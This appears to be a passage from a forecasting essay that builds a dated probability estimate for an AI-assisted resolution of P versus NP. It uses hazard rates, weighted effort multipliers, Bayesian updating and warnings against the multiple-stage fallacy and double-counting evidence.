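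Forecasters can make more progress with a narrower event, such as whether by March 2028 some method will find at least 90% of the flaws that an independent team has hidden in a set of leading models. This copies the design of the protein contest, with hidden answers and a score fixed in advance. But the protein organisers could take their answers from nature, while here people would have to plant the flaws. Planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training, so a high score would be weaker evidence about alignment than AlphaFold2's was about proteins.

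## How can the evidence be combined into a dated forecast?

P versus NP is a useful test because it is still open, AI has just solved some related problems, and two experts who have studied it for decades disagree about when a proof will come. Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that someone will settle it with substantial help from AI within two years and within ten.

### Finding and checking

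Computational Complexity introduces the problem with the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, a computer can check all 44,850 pairs in an instant. But nobody knows a much faster way to find such a group than trying every set of 300 users.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers come with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, such as the list of 300 friends. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the question is whether the two classes are the same. The friends problem is one of tens of thousands that are NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.

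Solving one large case of a problem doesn't show how the difficulty grows for larger cases. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Other researchers needed 14 more months, and the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer, to prove that no tour was shorter.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Fortnow and Eurasia Review. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October did not settle it, because the new algorithm for 3SAT still takes far longer than polynomial time. A company could have an unpublished proof. Basu and Sabin (2026) report speculation of this kind in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, but rumours are not enough to resolve a forecast.

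### Defining the event

The forecast resolves "yes" if all of the following happen by the end of 2028, for the two-year version, or the end of 2036, for the ten-year version:

1. Someone publishes a proof that P = NP or that P ≠ NP.
2. Lean accepts the proof, and complexity theorists confirm that the formal statement means what it should.
3. A panel of five complexity theorists agrees that the AI's part meets FRI's standard of substantial assistance.

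A proof that the usual axioms can't settle the question does not count, and neither does publication in a journal without a Lean check. In July 2021, a supposed solution appeared on the website of a respected computer science journal because of an administrative mistake, according to MIT Technology Review.

### Three multipliers

The half-life of about 100 years for famous conjectures gives a starting hazard of 0.7% a year. The forecaster doesn't know how much AI multiplies the useful effort on this problem, so she considers multipliers of 1, 10 and 100, which give hazards of 0.7%, 7% and 69% a year. A hazard of 69% a year means a 50% chance of a solution within one year, because the chance that the problem is still open shrinks continuously. She then weights the three scenarios.

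| Effort multiplier | Weight | Within two years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.4% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 13% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 75% | 99.9% |
| Weighted average | | 28% | 52% |

The weights are illustrative, and they affect the forecast more than anything else in the calculation. Moving 0.2 of the weight from a multiplier of 1 to a multiplier of 100 adds 15 percentage points to the two-year forecast. The starting hazard matters less. Hisano and Sornette's rate of 1% a year would raise the forecast to 34%, while Davidson's method, with the inputs used earlier for conjectures, would lower it to 21%.

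### What the VP ≠ VNP proofs changed

The strongest recent evidence about the multiplier is the pair of proofs that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 23 November 2026. They concern the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, both are sums of a huge number of products, and they differ only in that the determinant has some minus signs. Those minus signs allow a shortcut that lets a computer find the determinant quickly, but nobody had found a similar shortcut for the permanent.

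In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that VP ≠ VNP. VP is roughly the class of polynomials that can be computed with a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications. VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent, and the conjecture means that the permanent is not in VP. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an n-by-n table needs at least about n^((log n)^(1/3)) operations, ignoring constants. The exponent keeps growing, so the total eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. But the exponent grows slowly, and is only about 2.7 for a table with a million rows.

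The proofs are also interesting for how they get round known obstacles. 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) lists three barriers to proving P ≠ NP:

- **Relativization (1975).** Diagonalization builds a problem on which every fast program fails at least once. Such arguments usually work just as well if all programs can consult a magic box that answers certain questions instantly. But P equals NP with some boxes and not with others, so an argument that ignores the box can't settle the question.
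- **Natural proofs (1994).** Most proofs that small circuits can't do some task rely on a property that is easy to test and common among random functions. If such a proof showed that P ≠ NP, the same property would break random-number generators that cryptographers believe are secure.
- **Algebrization (2008).** Adding the standard algebraic techniques to diagonalization is still not enough.

These barriers rule out certain proof methods but leave open whether the result can be proved another way. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) explains that both VP ≠ VNP proofs seem to compress a computation and then diagonalize, which should let them avoid the natural proofs barrier. He did not yet know how they get past an algebraic version of relativization. The proofs are a reason to doubt that the barriers would stop AI altogether.

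Bayes' rule can turn this evidence into weights. Suppose that before November the forecaster gave weights of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15 to multipliers of 1, 10 and 100, which implies a 16% chance within two years. Suppose she also thought results like these had a 9% chance of appearing that autumn if the multiplier for P versus NP was 1, 18% if it was 10 and 30% if it was 100. Multiplying each weight by the matching chance and rescaling gives about 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the weights in the table. The results could appear even if the multiplier was 1, because AI could be very good at algebraic problems and still be no help with P versus NP.

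### Aaronson and Fortnow

Fortnow thinks this last possibility is the true one. The day after the release, he called VP ≠ VNP the most important complexity result of the year so far, but wrote that it provides no technique for "the full power of computation". Algebraic circuits, which only add and multiply, may be much weaker than ordinary ones. For example, trying random numbers is an easy way to test whether an algebraic circuit always outputs zero. The corresponding question for ordinary logic circuits, whether any input makes the output true, is NP-complete even for very simple circuits. VP ≠ VNP doesn't even imply its counterpart for ordinary circuits, which is a weaker statement than the claim that NP problems need large circuits.

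Aaronson and Fortnow both believe that P ≠ NP, so they disagree only about how soon a proof will come. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis and rose to 96% after VP ≠ VNP. The 96% is his confidence that the statement is true, so it can't be used as the probability of a proof by a given date. On 24 November he asked whether the proof would come tomorrow, next week, next month or in a year, and answered "Who the hell knows?" A day later, after OpenAI's lower bound for matrix multiplication, he wrote that it was "not far".

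Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noticed another result in that paper, which OpenAI had not announced and which bears directly on Fortnow's objection. The result is that ordinary logic circuits need at least n(log n)^a gates, for some a above zero, to tell whether a list of n items contains a duplicate. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* explains that earlier bounds for such problems had grown only in proportion to n. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) has since used Lean to check the step from OpenAI's formal version to ordinary circuits, assuming the underlying hardness statement.

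AI has made some progress on ordinary circuits too, and the news came out the day after Fortnow repeated his prediction. But the new bound is only slightly larger than n, and a proof of P ≠ NP by this route would need one larger than every power of n. Zamir said that if the chance of settling P versus NP was 1% the day before, perhaps it was now 5%, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). He gave no deadline, so we can't score this estimate or compare it directly with the two-year figure.

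Fortnow's prediction that no proof will come in his lifetime is bolder than it sounds. If he lives another 30 years, a hazard of 0.7% a year gives a 19% chance of a proof by then, even if AI never helps. To be 95% sure that no proof will come, he would need a hazard about a quarter as high. He could defend that lower hazard by arguing that P versus NP is much harder than the average famous conjecture, and the three barriers support that argument. His argument that AI's new methods may not transfer is a good reason to keep substantial weight on a multiplier of 1. It is a weaker reason to go below the historical rate, because AI has recently found short proofs that experts had missed for decades. For example, OpenAI solved a famous problem in number theory with an eight-page proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, and Ben Green of Oxford shortened the proof to five pages.

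### The market's jump

Traders changed their forecasts much more than Zamir did. The finance writer Patrick McKenzie noted in late November that traders on real-money prediction markets put the chance that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 at more than 50%, up from 5% a week earlier. With the weights in the table, the chance of a proof before 2028 is only 19%. Even if the forecaster were certain that the multiplier was 100, the chance would be 52%.

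The earlier price also looks too low, since the weights from before November would have given 11%. But the new price is hard to justify with public evidence. Traders gave a 16% chance of a verified resolution in the last 37 days of 2026, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 250, and a much lower chance per day for 2027. This pattern makes sense if they suspected that a company already had a proof and was about to publish it, or if they were just excited.

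Aaronson is "virtually certain" that AI companies are holding back major results, but he means results in cryptography, and he is much less sure what they are. Because of the market, a forecaster without better information could give somewhat more weight to a multiplier of 100, but she shouldn't adopt the market's price.

### Three smaller corrections

The average of 28% is for finding a proof. The event also requires a check, and the AI must have provided substantial assistance.

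A day was enough for the Riemann proof, but stating P versus NP in Lean may be harder. In June, Fortnow wrote on the Computational Complexity blog that he couldn't get an AI to write a full Lean proof that P stays the same if you swap "yes" and "no" answers, though the proof is trivial on paper. By November, AI was producing Lean proofs of major complexity results, so three months is a cautious allowance.

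There may also be no proof to find. If the forecaster gives this a 5% chance, she multiplies by 0.95, using the formula for in-principle arguments. This lowers the original 28% by only 1.4 points, so a perfect argument that a proof exists would raise her forecast very little.

Finally, people might find the proof without much help from AI. With a multiplier of 10, about a tenth of the useful effort is ordinary human work, so she removes a tenth of that scenario's probability. She removes a hundredth when the multiplier is 100 and all of it when the multiplier is 1.

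| | Within two years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 28% | 52% |
| After allowing three months for checking | 26% | 52% |
| After a 5% chance that no proof exists | 25% | 49% |
| After removing proofs without substantial AI help | 24% | 45% |

The forecast is therefore about 24% by the end of 2028 and 45% by the end of 2036. The three corrections together change the two-year figure by about four points, much less than reasonable disagreement about the weights would.

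### Multiplying too many steps

A forecaster could instead list everything that has to go right. AI companies must keep working on the problem (80%), their models must improve enough (60%), a route past the barriers must be within reach (50%) and a model must find it (50%). Someone must then write the proof in Lean (80%), the company must publish it (90%) and the judges must accept that the AI's help was substantial (90%). None of these invented numbers looks unreasonable, but their product is 8%, a third of the 24% above.

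Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example is an August 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance came to about 2%, but he won. Yudkowsky argues that people who make such lists don't raise the later probabilities enough to reflect success at the earlier stages, avoid probabilities close to 100%, and leave out other ways of reaching the same result.

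All three mistakes could affect the list for P versus NP. A model that can find a proof of P ≠ NP can almost certainly write it in Lean, so 80% is too low for that step. The proof could also come from outside the large companies. One of Aaronson's readers pointed him to a website where people contribute money and AI agents to a shared search for a proof. Small errors compound over a long list, since seven steps at 80% each give 21% and seven at 90% give 48%.

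Defenders of the method reply that events with many requirements are less likely, and that people often forget this. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people thought a woman was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Calling a list of steps a fallacy also doesn't identify which number is wrong, and one wrong forecast about Trump doesn't show that the method fails in general.

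A forecaster should estimate the probability of each step assuming all the earlier ones succeeded, multiply these probabilities, and add the probability that another route solves the problem instead. She should then compare the result with a forecast made in a different way. A hazard rate is useful for this comparison because the historical record already includes every way in which attempts failed. If the two methods give 8% and 24%, she should find which steps account for the difference before averaging the forecasts.

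### Counting the same evidence twice

Much of the evidence from November has a common source. Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP on the same day with similar techniques. The result about duplicates was a step in OpenAI's proof about matrices. Aaronson's optimism, Zamir's 5% and the market's jump are largely reactions to these results.

If the forecaster updates on the proofs, then repeats that update for Aaronson's reaction and again for the market's, her weights become 0.06, 0.32 and 0.63. Her two-year average rises from 28% to 51%, although she has learned almost nothing new. Zamir's move from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about five, and applying that factor to her 28% would give 67%.

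Pessimists can make the same mistake. The age of the problem, the lack of a promising approach and Fortnow's prediction all partly reflect 55 years of failed attempts, and the starting hazard already accounts for much of that failure.

An expert's opinion should still count for whatever it adds to the public facts. Fortnow and Aaronson understand the proofs better than most forecasters, and some traders may know things that companies have not announced. The forecaster should ask how likely each opinion would have been, given the theorems she has already taken into account. Aaronson's excitement after VP ≠ VNP was likely whether or not P versus NP was about to be solved.

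### Rules for updating, fixed in advance

Forecasters can easily treat any new result as evidence for what they already believed. They can guard against this by writing down now what they would expect to see under each multiplier.

Fortnow has named two problems that should be "galactically simpler" than P versus NP. One is to show that 3SAT and its relatives have no quadratic-time algorithm. The other is to show that any problem computers can solve quickly with random numbers can be solved without them in less than exponential time. He expected people to fail at these too. Suppose the chance that AI solves at least one of them by the end of 2027 is 5% if the multiplier is 1, 25% if it is 10 and 75% if it is 100. Suppose also that the chance that AI proves a circuit lower bound of n^(1+c), with c above zero, for a problem in NP by then is 10%, 30% and 60% for the same three multipliers.

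If P versus NP is still open at the end of 2027, the forecaster would then replace her two-year average of 28% as follows:

| What else she knows at the end of 2027 | Average for the next two years |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 20% |
| AI has solved one of Fortnow's simpler problems | 44% |
| AI has solved neither of them | 11% |
| AI has proved the larger circuit bound | 36% |

She should use one row at a time, because a method that solved one of Fortnow's problems might also give the larger circuit bound. All four rows assume that companies keep trying. Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) reports that some leading researchers question whether companies should release certain future models or even use them internally. If companies or governments restrict this work, she should lower the multipliers themselves, since a year without a proof would then be weaker evidence of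 what AI can do.

Other developments are harder to put numbers on, but she can decide now which way they should move the forecast. A theorem showing that the methods used to prove VP ≠ VNP can't work for ordinary circuits should lower it, perhaps by several points. A failed attempt that lasts a day or two should barely change it, since Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August and succeeded, with Alpöge's direction, in November. A shorter proof of VP ≠ VNP should not change it unless the new proof also works for ordinary circuits.
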